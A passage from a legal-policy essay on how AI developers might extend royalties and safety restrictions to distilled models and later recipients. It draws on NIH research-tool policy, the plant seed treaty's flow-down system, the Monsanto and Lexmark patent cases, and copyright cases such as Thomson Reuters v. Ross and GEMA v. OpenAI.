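NIH then set a general policy for the institutions it funds. In its final guidelines, NIH (1999) called it inappropriate to charge royalties on products that do not embody the tool when a company wants the tool only for its own research, because such royalties discourage people from using tools. A university could charge a signing fee or an annual fee instead. Royalties remained acceptable if the company sold the tool itself or built it into a product.

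The current NIH policy keeps this rule but is more flexible about materials that NIH-funded scientists obtain from companies. The scientists may give the company a free, non-exclusive licence to improvements in its own material and, if the material is unique, an option on inventions made directly with it. They may not accept a definition of "materials" that covers anything they could not have made without the company's material. Penn's second agreement with St. Jude used nearly the same words as that definition, though in a clause about commercial products.

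NIH has no general objection to conduct terms. Its short letter for sending out materials limits human use, commercial research and onward transfer in much the same way as the UBMTA. Reichman and colleagues, who worked in NIH's technology transfer office, describe a longer version for genetically altered animals. A scientist who cross-breeds the animals may give the offspring to other non-profit institutions, but only under an agreement that discloses the provider's rights and limits the new recipient to teaching and non-profit research.

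NIH made its policy a condition of grants, not a regulation, so it could only ask companies to follow it. The evidence behind the policy was mostly testimony. The working group heard most from university staff who negotiated these agreements and disliked them, and it got conflicting accounts of how common restrictive terms were in agreements between universities.

### What patents could not reach

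Tool owners also tried to claim later products through patent law, which does not depend on a promise from the user. American courts gave them little help.

Housey Pharmaceuticals owned patents on a method of screening for substances that block or activate a protein. US law lets a patent owner act against imports of a product "made by" a patented process, and Housey argued that this covered both the knowledge Bayer gained from screening and any drug Bayer identified that way. In *Bayer v. Housey* (2003), the Federal Circuit, the court that hears US patent appeals, held that the law covers manufactured physical goods and not information. The court also held that the law did not cover the drug, because identifying a drug by a method is different from making it by that method. An AI developer with a patented training method would face a similar difficulty in stopping imports of the resulting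 weights, since it would have to show that a file of numbers is a manufactured good.

The University of Rochester tried to claim the drugs in advance. Its scientists had found that the body has two forms of an enzyme, COX-1 and COX-2, and that a drug blocking only COX-2 could reduce inflammation with less harm to the stomach. The university patented the method of treating people with any compound that did this, and sued the makers of Celebrex. In *University of Rochester v. Searle* (2004), the same court held the patent invalid because it did not describe any compound that would work.

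In *Kimble v. Marvel* (2015), the Supreme Court kept its 1964 rule that a patent owner cannot charge royalties for use after the patent expires. Marvel had bought Stephen Kimble's patent for a lump sum plus 3% of sales, with no end date. Parties may still spread payment for earlier use over later years, or base a royalty on something other than a patent. A reach-through royalty could therefore probably continue after the patent expires if the parties wrote it as delayed payment for research done during the patent's life. The rule is about payment for patents, so it would not by itself end a safety restriction in an ordinary contract.

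After these decisions, a tool's owner who wanted a share of discoveries that did not contain the tool usually had to get a promise from the user before handing the tool over.

### Ten tools at 2% each

Royalties that are small individually can together make a drug unprofitable. A drug company may use ten patented tools to develop one product. If each owner takes a 2% royalty, together they take 20% of sales, or $100 million a year on a drug with annual sales of $500 million. If the drug would earn a profit of 15% of sales before royalties, seven royalties would cut the profit to 1% of sales, and an eighth would turn it into a loss. With all ten, the company would lose $25 million a year, so it would not develop the drug and the owners would get nothing.

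Economists and licensing lawyers call this royalty stacking. The owners could avoid it by capping the total at, say, 5% and accepting 0.5% each, but every licence would need a clause that lowers its rate when other owners have claims.

Joan Leonard, general counsel of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and a member of the working group, explained the case for reach-through terms to the National Research Council. A small company with a single technology has to earn its living from it, she said, so its users must either "pay me now" or "pay me later". Universities had already refused to pay DuPont upfront. The working group found that some biotechnology companies also preferred a royalty to a steep fee, perhaps hoping to pass the obligation to a pharmaceutical company later.

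Leonard also explained that, to a scientist, the tool is one of many things that go into a long project, and it is hard to justify giving up rights in the whole project for it. Providers tend to overvalue their tools, and users undervalue them. Exclusive options cause more trouble than royalties because a university can promise an exclusive licence only once. A University of California official described asking three companies to share rights with an existing licensee that was willing to share, and all three refused.

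NIH heard the pay-later argument during the consultation on its guidelines and rejected it. It replied that such deals restrict access to the next generation of tools and add to the competing claims, and it told funded institutions to make them only rarely and under close control. Reach-through terms make much more sense in a single negotiated deal between companies that can keep track of their other obligations than as a standard form for hundreds of laboratories.

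### OpenAI's version of "pay me later"

The idea has returned in AI. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (January 2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, proposed "licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing" as ways for the company to share in the value its models create. According to The Information, she suggested at Davos that OpenAI could take a licence to a drug discovered with its technology. Some people took this to mean that OpenAI would claim part of individual users' discoveries. OpenAI's Kevin Weil replied that Friar had meant partnerships with large organisations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*.

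OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February that the company could cover a drug company's costs of using its models and then "get some royalty" from the discoveries, though it had no such partnerships at the time (*Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work* (Albergotti, 2026) compares this to giving Stephen King free Microsoft Word in exchange for a share of his next book, and argues that clinical trials hold up new medicines more than discovery does. Altman saw OpenAI as an investor in projects that need a lot of capital. This is a better argument for royalties than "but for", because an investor shares the risk of failure.

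OpenAI announced a partnership with the drug company Novo Nordisk in April, but neither company responded to The Daily Upside's request for comment (*OpenAI Teams with Novo Nordisk to Speed Prescription Drug Development*). None of these reports identifies a signed contract with a royalty on discoveries. An AI company can also avoid the need for such a contract by looking for drugs itself. Anthropic announced its own drug discovery work in October, according to Ellis-Taitt's *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers* (2026).

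### Money and conduct

A royalty is based on visible sales. A regulator approves the drug, the company records its revenue, and the tool owner asks for a percentage. If the company underpays, the owner can collect the difference later, with interest. The owner also has a financial reason to check for underpayment.

Someone must monitor compliance with a safety restriction for as long as anyone uses the product. If B promises that nobody will use S1 for weapons work, a breach would leave no sales figures for A to check, and it may happen on a customer's own computers. A would pay for the monitoring and earn nothing from it, and a late payment would not undo the harm from a breach.

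Some objections to royalties do not apply to safety terms. Universities complained that a provider's share was out of proportion to its contribution, but a ban on weapons work takes no share of B's revenue. What S1 can do justifies the ban, regardless of how much of its ability came from T. B can also still sell a customer exclusive rights to S1, unless A reserves a veto over transfers.

Stacking applies to only some safety terms. Suppose B distils S1 from ten teachers, and each teacher's developer asks for the same safety term.

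| Term in each of the ten contracts | What B faces in total |
|---|---|
| Royalty of 2% | 20% of sales |
| Ban on weapons work | One ban |
| Duty of notice | Ten notices |
| Duty to test before release | One set of tests if the developers agree on it, otherwise up to ten |
| Audit of one week a year | Ten weeks of audits a year |
| Withdrawal on demand, with a 1% chance each year that a given developer demands it | A chance of about 10% a year of losing S1 |

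The last figure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, if the developers act independently. The bans overlap only because they are identical. If one of the ten licences also forbade medical advice, as BigScience's does, B could not sell S1 to a hospital for that purpose, even if the other nine allowed it. A standard list of restrictions would help, as the UBMTA did by sparing universities from negotiating every shipment.

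Poor records are a bigger problem for safety terms than for royalties. The working group worried that a university might lose track of which tools had contributed to an invention, and so be unable to assure a buyer that nobody else had a claim on it. An owner collecting royalties needs that history when a product goes on sale, but a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in T needs to know immediately which models came from it, perhaps years after B trained S1.

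Safety terms are also easier to abuse. The working group found that some scientists used transfer agreements to delay or block a competitor while appearing willing to cooperate. A developer could do the same by refusing consent on safety grounds, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the reason was genuine. Conditions that B can meet without A's consent, such as passing a named test, are harder to abuse this way.

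A could combine the two kinds of claim. A royalty on S1 would give A regular sales reports and money for audits. But A would then lose income whenever it ordered B to withdraw S1, which would give it a reason to delay when something goes wrong. A fixed annual fee, like those NIH accepts for companies' internal use of research tools, would reduce this conflict because A's income would not grow with S1's sales.

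## Who is bound: assent, privity and flow-down clauses

A's definition of a derivative applies only to companies that have agreed to it, however well it is written. B, C and D got their models or data in different ways, so they differ in what they agreed to.

### Whether B agreed

If A and B negotiated and signed a distillation deal, B can hardly deny that it agreed. Most customers of a frontier model accept standard terms on a web page instead. American courts enforce such terms if the page gave reasonable notice of them and the customer did something that clearly showed agreement.

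Lawyers classify the pages by their design. In a clickwrap, the customer ticks a box or presses a button to accept the terms, and courts usually enforce them. A browsewrap is only a link, often at the foot of a page, to terms that supposedly bind everyone who uses the site. Courts usually refuse to enforce those terms against someone who did not know about them. A sign-in-wrap falls in between. It has a notice near the sign-up button that signing up means accepting the terms, with a link to them.

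Sign-in-wraps have become risky in California, where many AI companies are based. Katherine Chabolla signed up for ClassPass, which sells access to fitness classes, through three screens. She later sued, and ClassPass argued that its terms required arbitration. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that she had never agreed to the terms. According to Fenwick's *That's a Wrap*, the notice was in small grey type outside the natural path through the page, and its wording did not match the button. If a notice says "by signing up, you agree" and the button says "Continue", a customer can press the button without realising that this counts as agreement.

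The court rejected another sign-in-wrap seven weeks later, in *Godun v. JustAnswer*, although one judge urged it to reconsider its approach (Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online User Agreements*). Other courts have been more lenient. IP & Media Law Updates' *Circuit Courts Provide Contrasting Perspectives on the Enforceability of Sign-In Wrap Agreements* (2025) contrasts the two decisions with one from the Fourth Circuit, which covers several eastern states. *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation?* (Goldman, 2026) describes a district judge's later ruling in ClassPass's favor, in a suit over unredeemable credits.

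A developer can avoid most of the uncertainty about assent by making customers tick a box to accept its terms. Assent is harder to establish when anyone can use a service without an account. Henderson and Lemley noted that in October 2024 OpenAI still offered a version of ChatGPT that required no login, so its users would not go through a sign-up screen.

Click-through acceptance also leaves room to dispute who agreed to the terms. If one of B's engineers opens an account with a personal email address, B may argue that the company never agreed to them. For a contract that includes audit rights, A would want a signature from someone with authority to bind B.

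### How B passes the terms to C

A flow-down clause reaches S2 only if the contract between B and C also includes the duty to pass the terms on. If B leaves that duty out, C must obey the usage restriction but can give S2 to another company without conditions.

Databricks, a data-analysis company that sells access to Google's proprietary models on its own platform, requires customers who want those models to accept flow-down terms. Customers may not use the models for clinical purposes or for activities where a failure could reasonably be expected to cause death, such as running life support. They also may not use the outputs to create or improve similar models. Databricks can suspend a customer if it suspects a breach, and it can give Google consumption data that identifies the customer.

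The customer makes these promises to Databricks. Google can find out who the customer is and put pressure on Databricks, but no clause in the terms allows Google to sue the customer directly.

The customer also promises not to "allow any third party" to do what the terms forbid. This makes the customer responsible for other people's conduct, but it does not bind those people. Suppose a software company breaks the terms by distilling a Google model and sells the student model to a hospital. Databricks has a claim against the software company over the training. The hospital has promised nothing to Databricks or Google and may never have heard of the restriction on clinical use. That restriction would not cover the student anyway, because it applies only to Google's models.

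A is in much the same position as Google. C is bound only if B passes on the terms, and even then the claim for a breach belongs to B. B may not want to sue a paying customer, especially when the misuse has cost B nothing. A can require B to enforce the terms or to transfer its claims to A, as Juno took control of St. Jude's claims against Penn. Either arrangement depends on B cooperating and still being in business.

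The terms can get lost at each transfer. If nine companies in ten pass them on correctly, the terms survive five transfers only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A careful company later in the chain can't restore them because it doesn't know what they were.

### Models that arrive without their licence

Suppose someone copies S1 from B's page to another site without the licence, and C downloads it there. C has neither seen nor accepted any terms, so it has no contract with anyone about how to use S1. A clause in the missing licence that treats use of the model as acceptance doesn't change this, because C had no notice of the clause. The outcome may be worse for A if the copy has the wrong licence, because C then has a document that appears to permit what A prohibited. Henderson and Lemley say researchers regularly re-upload models and derivatives under different licences, even though they shouldn't.

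Copyright protects open-source software even if the licence file is lost, because copying a program without a valid licence infringes the copyright. Henderson and Lemley doubt that most AI companies have a copyright to rely on.

They also consider whether terms could attach to the model itself. Courts have sometimes enforced conditions that travel with an object or piece of software and appear to each new user, as when a program displays its licence the first time it runs. B could package S1 in such a program, but model weights are a file of numbers, and C could load them into other software that never displays the terms.

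### Why D owes nothing

Company D, which trained on a public dataset of T's answers, does not enter a contract with A by learning where the answers came from. Even the person who collected the data may not have known. Henderson and Lemley cite evidence that people paid to label or write data often use a language model and submit its text without telling anyone.

A might still have a claim against the customer who collected and published the answers, if the terms forbade sharing or the customer worked with D to get around them. But Henderson and Lemley note that AI companies generally let customers share outputs, so a customer who ran thousands of queries for D would probably not have broken the terms. They compare this with *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, in which a court held that Twitter's owner could not show that it was injured when another company scraped public posts that Twitter's owner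 did not own. A developer that disclaims ownership of its model's answers would have similar trouble showing injury, and would struggle to put a figure on its loss. The customer might also be a student who could not pay damages.

A could forbid customers from publishing large collections of prompts and answers, which would interfere less with ordinary customers than a ban on sharing any output. This narrower ban would give A a clear claim against the publisher, but D would still be free to use any dataset that became public.

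Even if D is a customer of the same model for some other purpose, the terms may not cover the dataset. The Databricks terms define "Output" as what the model generates from inputs that an authorised user provides. A Databricks customer that trained on answers collected by a stranger could argue that those answers were not "Output". A developer could close this gap by defining outputs to include anything the customer knows the developer's model wrote, wherever the customer found it. That definition would bind D, but only because D had agreed to the terms for another purpose.

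### Giving an outsider the right to enforce

An exception to privity would let A enforce safety terms against C. In many countries, a third party can enforce a contract made for its benefit. American courts distinguish between people the parties meant to benefit and those who merely happen to gain, so a careful drafter would state in B's contract with C that the safety terms are meant to benefit A and that A may enforce them directly. A could then sue C even if B chose not to.

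Plant breeders have a worldwide contract that works this way. The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, which took effect in 2004, set up a shared pool of crop varieties, many of them in public gene banks. Anyone who takes seed from the pool must accept the *Standard Material Transfer Agreement* (2006) of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). A recipient can accept by signing it, clicking on a website, or opening a package with the terms inside. An official who signs must state that they have authority to bind their institution.

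The recipient may use the seed only for research, breeding and training for food and agriculture. The agreement expressly excludes pharmaceutical and industrial uses, so it restricts use in the same sense as a ban on medical advice.

Suppose a gene bank sends wheat to breeder X, who crosses it with another variety and sends the unfinished result to breeder Y. The agreement treats X's line as "derived from the Material, and hence distinct from it", but the terms still apply to it. X must sign a new copy of the standard agreement with Y, list the original wheat in an annex, state that the new line comes from it, and notify the treaty's Governing Body. Once X meets these requirements, it has no further responsibility for what Y does. This rule is gentler than the Databricks one and gives X a good reason to do the paperwork. X may also add its own conditions, including a price.

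The annex and the notice to the Governing Body would be useful for distilled models. If B had to name T whenever it passed on S1, and C had to name both T and S1 whenever it passed on S2, each company would know what its model came from. If they also had to notify A, A would have a list of companies to contact if it found a dangerous flaw in T.

The flow-down ends when a breeder puts a finished variety on the market. The breeder then owes a payment only if the variety contains the material and the breeder restricts others from using it for further research and breeding, for example with a patent. The rate is 1.1% of sales, less 30%, which comes to 0.77%. Someone who gets the product from a seller who has already paid owes nothing. A breeder may instead choose to pay a lower rate on all its sales of that crop for ten years.

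The payments go into a fund for the whole system, which creates a problem that a frontier developer would recognise. FAO's *International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture* (2009) explains that a gene bank has no interest in enforcing a payment it will not receive, and the breeder who owes the money won't enforce it either. The agreement therefore makes FAO the third-party beneficiary, acting for the system. FAO can demand information from both sides, including samples if necessary, and start a dispute on its own. Disputes begin with negotiation and mediation and can go to binding arbitration if these fail. FAO can only spend what is in a dedicated reserve on this work, so its power to enforce depends partly on what governments contribute.

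FAO's position does not remove the need for each recipient to agree. If X gives the wheat to Y without an agreement, FAO can pursue X, but Y has promised nothing. A treaty committee considering how to extend the alternative payment scheme to later recipients concluded that the later recipient "must accept these conditions" (FAO). Third-party rights would likewise let A act when B refuses to sue C, but they would not help if B never gave C the terms.

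The agreement has produced little money. The first payment based on sales of a commercial variety came in 2018, twelve years after the agreement's adoption, when the vegetable seed company Nunhems paid about $119,000. Breeding a variety takes years, and breeders who leave their varieties open to others owe nothing. Governments have tried to reform the system, including with a subscription that breeders would pay for access, but after 12 years of negotiations they again failed to agree in Lima in November 2025 (IISD's *11th Session of the ITPGRFA Governing Body*, 2025). The chair's proposal to adopt the revised agreement at once and settle the payment rates at the next session also failed, and the question went to further talks before that session (Down To Earth's *Access and Benefit Sharing talks in Lima end*).

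Judging the flow-down by the payments would be unfair, because they serve different purposes. Still, the treaty had advantages that A lacks. Governments agreed on a single text for everyone, and the beneficiary was a UN agency that did not compete with the breeders. If many AI developers wanted the same safety terms, they could name a public body as the beneficiary, which would reduce the risk of a developer using the terms to obstruct a rival.

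### The television case

An American court is now considering what happens when a licence doesn't name its beneficiaries. In 2018 the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that promotes free software, bought a Vizio television that ran on Linux. Linux carries the GNU General Public License version 2 (GPLv2), which requires companies that distribute it to make the source code available. One way to comply is to include a written offer, valid for at least three years, to supply the code to "any third party" (GPLv2, quoted in Orange County Superior Court, 2025). The Conservancy asked Vizio for the code, was not satisfied with what it got, and sued in 2021.

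The Conservancy did not write the software or negotiate the licence. It argues that Vizio accepted a contract with Linux's developers when it used their work, and that the contract is meant to benefit people who buy the televisions. DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024) reports that in December 2023 the court let the claim go ahead and rejected Vizio's argument that federal copyright law ruled it out.

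The licence's history has made the Conservancy's case harder. Vizio pointed to earlier statements suggesting that only copyright holders could enforce the licence. *We Were Wrong About the GPLs* (Mitchell, 2023) describes the Conservancy's lawyers telling the court that their own published guidance, and the Free Software Foundation's, had been legally wrong.

The Conservancy also argues that Vizio made it a direct promise, because a menu on the television offered the source code and a Conservancy employee accepted the offer through customer support. In December 2025 the judge issued a tentative ruling that Vizio owed the Conservancy the code (Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025)). Her order of February 2026 sent both arguments to trial instead. According to Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026), she found disputes over the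 evidence of the licence's intent and scope, and over who had asked for the code and when. She had also ruled, in Vizio's favour, that GPLv2 does not oblige a manufacturer to let owners reinstall modified software. The Conservancy lists the case as ongoing, with a trial in late 2026.

A wants to enforce terms against companies further down the chain, while the Conservancy, at the end of its chain, claims a right to enforce them against the company above it. Both rights could be useful for distilled models. With a right like the Conservancy's, a hospital that bought S1 could demand that B name S1's teacher model and hand over the safety tests that A's contract required. The hospital has more reason than A to ask, since its patients would suffer if the tests were missing.

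A drafter who wants either kind of right should state it in the contract. A sentence in GPLv2 stating who could enforce the license might have spared the parties five years of litigation over that question.

The table assumes that A's contract with B contains a flow-down clause and covers distilled models. It leaves out rights that do not depend on a promise, such as patents and trade secrets.

| Situation | Who has promised what | Whom can A sue in contract? |
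|---|---|---|
| B signs with A and distils S1 | B has promised A to keep the terms and pass them on | B |
| B gives S1 to C without the terms | C has promised nothing | B, for the omission |
| B gives C the terms, but their contract does not mention A | C has promised B | B, if it broke its own promises; C only if a court finds that A was a meant beneficiary |
| B gives C the terms and names A as beneficiary | C has promised B, and A may enforce the promise | B or C, whichever broke its promise |
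| C gives S2 to another company | The new company has promised C, if C passed on the terms | The new company, if its contract names A; C, if C left out the terms and its own contract names A |
| A stranger re-uploads S1 without a licence, and C downloads it | C has promised nothing | The stranger, if it had agreed to terms that A can enforce |
| A customer publishes T's answers, and D trains on them | The customer has promised A to keep the API terms; D has promised nothing | The customer, if the terms forbade sharing |

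## Legal rights that bind people who never signed

Contract law gives A no claim against D, and often none against C. Seed companies had the same problem with farmers who got seed from other farmers. They dealt with it through patents, which bind people whether or not they agreed to anything. To hold the whole chain to its terms, a frontier developer would need a similar right, and it is doubtful that one exists.

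### Monsanto's seeds

Monsanto's Roundup Ready soybeans contain an added gene that lets them survive glyphosate, a common weedkiller, so a farmer can spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. Every bean the plant produces also has the gene, so a farmer who kept part of each harvest would never need to buy seed again. At 30 beans to a plant, a single seed could have 656 billion descendants after eight generations.

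Monsanto therefore sold the seed only to growers who accepted a licence. As the Supreme Court described it in *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013), the licence let growers plant the seed for one season and then eat the crop or sell it as a commodity. They could not save beans for replanting or supply them to anyone else for that purpose. Some versions also let Monsanto's representatives examine a grower's records and take samples from fields and storage bins.

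Monsanto actively enforced these terms. Justia's *Organic Seed Growers & Trade Assoc. v. Monsanto Co* (2013) counts 144 patent suits between 1997 and 2010 and about 700 other cases settled without litigation, or about 60 disputes a year. Monsanto said in Hoosier Ag Today that it sold seed to more than 250,000 American farmers a year and that many of its tips came from farmers who had seen a neighbour saving seed. No-Till Farmer's *Monsanto Suing Growers* gives the company's own figures from the early 2000s, with an average settlement of $99,200 and a maximum of $3.02 million. *Monsanto Assault on US Farmers Detailed in New Report*, from the Center for Food Safety, which campaigns against the company's practices, put the annual enforcement budget at $10 million.

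Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer, found a way around the contract. He bought licensed seed for his main crop every year and kept to the terms. For a riskier late-season crop, he bought beans meant for food and animal feed from a grain elevator, a business that buys and stores local harvests. Most farmers nearby grew Roundup Ready, so many of the beans had the gene. Bowman planted them, sprayed the field, and saved beans from the surviving plants to sow the next year. He harvested eight crops this way. According to Oyez (2012), an archive of Supreme Court cases, Monsanto contacted him in 2006 to examine his planting and found its patented material in the late crops. The trial court awarded Monsanto $84,456.

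No licence came with the elevator's beans, so Monsanto relied on its patents. Bowman invoked patent exhaustion, the rule that a patent owner's rights in an item end once someone sells it with the owner's permission. He argued that the sale to the elevator had ended Monsanto's rights in those beans. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that exhaustion let him use the beans he had bought but not make new ones by growing a crop. Bowman also argued that soybeans sprout by themselves. Justice Kagan called this the "blame-the-bean defense" and noted that he had chosen, planted, sprayed and harvested every generation.

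Bowman was in nearly the same position as C would be if B left out the terms, and he still lost. But the terms that bound him were limits on copying. The court said that Bowman could have resold the elevator's beans, eaten them or fed them to his animals, and that Monsanto "would have no business interfering in those uses". A's usage restriction concerns what C does with a model it already has, so using a lawfully bought copy of S1 for weapons work is closer to feeding the beans to animals than to planting them.

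### When a sale ends the patent holder's control

Four years later the Supreme Court considered a restriction on use in *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017). Lexmark sold some toner cartridges at a discount to customers who signed a promise to use each cartridge only once and return it only to Lexmark. Other companies bought the empty cartridges, refilled them and sold them. Lexmark could have sued its customers, but that would have been bad for business, so it sued the refillers for patent infringement.

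The court held that Lexmark's patent rights in a cartridge ended when it sold the cartridge, however clearly it had stated the restriction. Lexmark could still enforce its contracts with customers, but the refillers had not signed any. Patent rights also end when a company authorised by the patent owner makes the sale. If A held a patent covering S1 and allowed B to sell copies, each authorised sale would end A's patent rights in that copy, even if the buyer had promised B to avoid weapons work.

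A would do better to license copies instead of selling them, since a patent owner can limit what a licensee does. It could also use its patent to stop C from making further copies of S1. But C has to copy a model's weights into a computer's memory to run it, and the court in *Bowman* expressly left open how exhaustion applies when copying is a necessary but incidental step in using a product.

A patent that binds people who never agreed to it also binds those who infringe by accident. In a case published on Justia, organic and conventional growers feared that Monsanto's genes would get into their crops and expose them to lawsuits, so they asked a court to rule in advance that they were not infringing. The court dismissed their case because Monsanto had given assurances that it would not sue over inadvertent traces. If A ever had a right that covered everything trained on T's answers, the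 developer of model N, which has 2% of its text from T, would want a similar assurance.

The right also expires, as DuPont's patents on Cre-lox did. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, asked a federal judge in July to dismiss an antitrust suit by Latham Quality, an independent seed company. The dispute is over licence fees for corn technology whose last patents have expired, according to Law360's *Bayer Defends Fees For Seed Tech With Expired Patents*. Without the patents, Bayer's control depends on the contract. Latham also says Bayer made it too hard to develop an off-patent seed (Clayton, 2026, *Bayer Asks Court to Throw Out Latham Antitrust Case Over Glyphosate Corn Seed*).

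A developer would struggle to get the right patent. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), the Federal Circuit held that applying generic machine learning to a new kind of data is not patentable. A could patent a real improvement in how models are built or trained. But while a soybean inherits the patented gene from its parent, S1 need not inherit T's architecture or training method. B can train any network on T's answers, using techniques that have been public since at least 2015. A would therefore have a patent claim against C or D only if their own models used the patented invention. Even then, an authorised sale by B would end A's claim over C's use of the purchased copy.

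### Copyright as conditional permission

Open-source programmers use copyright to bind people who never signed a contract. Robert Jacobsen wrote software for controlling model trains and gave it away under a licence that required anyone who distributed it to keep the authors' names and copyright notices and to describe any changes. Matthew Katzer's company put some of the files in a commercial product without meeting these terms. A trial judge thought this was at most a breach of contract. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the Federal Circuit held that the licence gave permission to copy only on those conditions, so copying without meeting them could infringe Jacobsen's copyright.

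This is why open-source software stays protected even when its licence file goes missing. But the method works only for some terms. Henderson and Lemley explain that courts distinguish conditions, which define the permission to copy, from covenants, which are promises that the copyright owner can enforce only in contract. Blizzard, which makes the online game World of Warcraft, forbade players to use programs that played for them. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that players who used such programs were not infringing copyright, because the ban had too little to do with the rights that copyright protects, such as copying and distribution. A safety term such as a ban on weapons work looks much more like Blizzard's rule than Jacobsen's.

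Some of A's other obligations could pass the test. A licence could prohibit distributing copies of a model without a notice naming its teacher, or before the model has passed a specified safety test. Both conditions govern distribution, and the notice is almost the same as the one Jacobsen required. All of this assumes there is a copyright to license.

### Copyright in weights and in answers

US copyright protects only what a human created, and the best argument against copyright in weights is that no human chose them. The developer picks the data and the method, but an algorithm sets the numbers. The US Copyright Office compares a user's prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist, who decides how to carry them out. Henderson and Lemley think the comparison also fits training. Copyright also excludes systems and methods of operation, however valuable they are. In the essay *Shadow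 Derivatives* (2026), McCabe, a former corporate intellectual property lawyer, argues that weights are internal states that let a system predict things and that nobody can read them as expression.

Developers can answer that copyright protects a program's object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people cannot read it, and that anyone who downloads a model copies its file exactly. Henderson and Lemley reply that weights, unlike object code, are not a mechanical translation of something a programmer wrote. A developer could also claim copyright as the compiler of the training data, but this requires some creativity in choosing what to include, and collecting most of the web with automatic filters shows very little. The argument would be stronger for a small set of examples that A's staff chose and edited by hand, though copyright would protect their selection and not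 what the model learned from it. The software that runs the model is easier to protect, but C can use different software.

The case for copyright in answers is weaker still, at least in the United States. Under the Copyright Office's approach, a machine's answer to a prompt usually has no human author. If anyone has a claim, it is probably the customer, who wrote the prompt and may have edited the result. Most developers have also given up whatever rights they might have. OpenAI assigns its interest in the output, "if any", to the user. Anthropic's consumer terms, as Henderson and Lemley quote them, do the same "subject to your compliance" with the terms. A distiller who broke those terms would arguably get no rights, but if no copyright exists, Anthropic has none to enforce either. In Britain, a 1988 statute gives copyright in computer-generated works to the person who made the arrangements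 for creating them, but that could easily be the customer.

Even if a court recognised copyright in T's weights, A would have to show that S1 is a derivative work, which the law defines much more narrowly than AI licences do. A derivative work must recast or adapt the original's expression, and it infringes only if it is substantially similar to the original. S1's weights need not resemble T's at all. McCabe calls things that are derivative only because a contract defines them that way "contractual derivatives", and a definition in B's contract cannot enlarge A's copyright against C. Philipp (2026), in *From Prompt to Clone*, also finds that distillation is unlikely to infringe copyright under existing US law.

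A recent appeal shows what A could do if it owned the answers. In the Third Circuit case *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), Ross was a start-up that wanted to compete with Westlaw, a legal research service. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which summarise each point of law in a case, and link them to the passages they came from. Ross hired a company called LegalEase to write about 25,000 training memos. Each memo had a legal question and several passages from judgments, graded by how well they answered the question. LegalEase used thousands of headnotes to write the questions. The passages graded "great" were most often the ones that Westlaw had linked to the headnote, so Ross's program was learning to imitate the judgement of Westlaw's editors.

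That is fairly close to distillation. Ross's program showed users only text from court opinions, never the headnotes. The appeal court, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, still held in September that the 2,243 headnotes at issue were original enough for copyright. It also held that Ross's use of them was not fair use, the defence that allows some copying without permission, because Ross was building a direct competitor for a very similar purpose. Ross did not dispute on appeal that it was responsible for what LegalEase copied, so hiring an intermediary did not protect it.

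The ruling has divided commentators. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues that the court's fair use reasoning should worry companies sued over generative AI. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. The judges stressed that Ross's system was not generative AI. Copyright lawyers expect other courts to test the reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

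A frontier developer would find it hard to use *Ross* against a distiller, because people wrote the headnotes in that case, while T generated its own answers. Many developers also defend their own training on other people's work as fair use, and two federal judges in California accepted that defence in 2025, in cases against Anthropic and Meta. A company that relied on both those rulings and *Ross* would have to reconcile the two positions, though it could point to the competitive purpose in *Ross*.

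Two European courts have considered whether a trained model contains copies of its training data, which matters for C because C receives only the model. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (November 2025), Getty argued before the High Court in London that Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained partly on Getty's photographs, was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. The judge accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy, but held that Stable Diffusion was not one because its weights did not store or reproduce the photographs.

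A week later, a Munich court reached the opposite result in *GEMA v. OpenAI*. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, showed that ChatGPT would output the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that the model had memorised the lyrics and that this legally counted as reproduction, even though the text was spread across the model's parameters. Both were first-instance decisions, and they differed partly because the Munich court had evidence of the model outputting the lyrics.

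Under the London court's reasoning, S1 would not be a copy of T's answers, even if A owned them. Under the Munich court's reasoning, S1 would be a copy of the answers it had memorised, and anyone who duplicated S1 would also duplicate those answers. On that view, A's copyright could bind C and every later recipient. But A would need a copyrighted text for this, perhaps one that its staff wrote and trained T to repeat. Henderson and Lemley consider a version of this idea and doubt that developers would try it, because authors are making the same argument against them.

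If a court accepted that copyright protects model weights, B would presumably own the copyright in S1's weights because it trained S1. In return for permission to distil, A could require B to assign that copyright to A or to license S1 only on A's conditions. C would then need permission to copy S1 even if the licence file had gone missing. This is the most that copyright could offer A against C. A could not use the copyright in S1 against D, which trained its own model and would own any copyright in it. For a copyright claim against D, A would have to own the copyright in the answers in the dataset.

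### Trade secrets and the reverse-engineering defence

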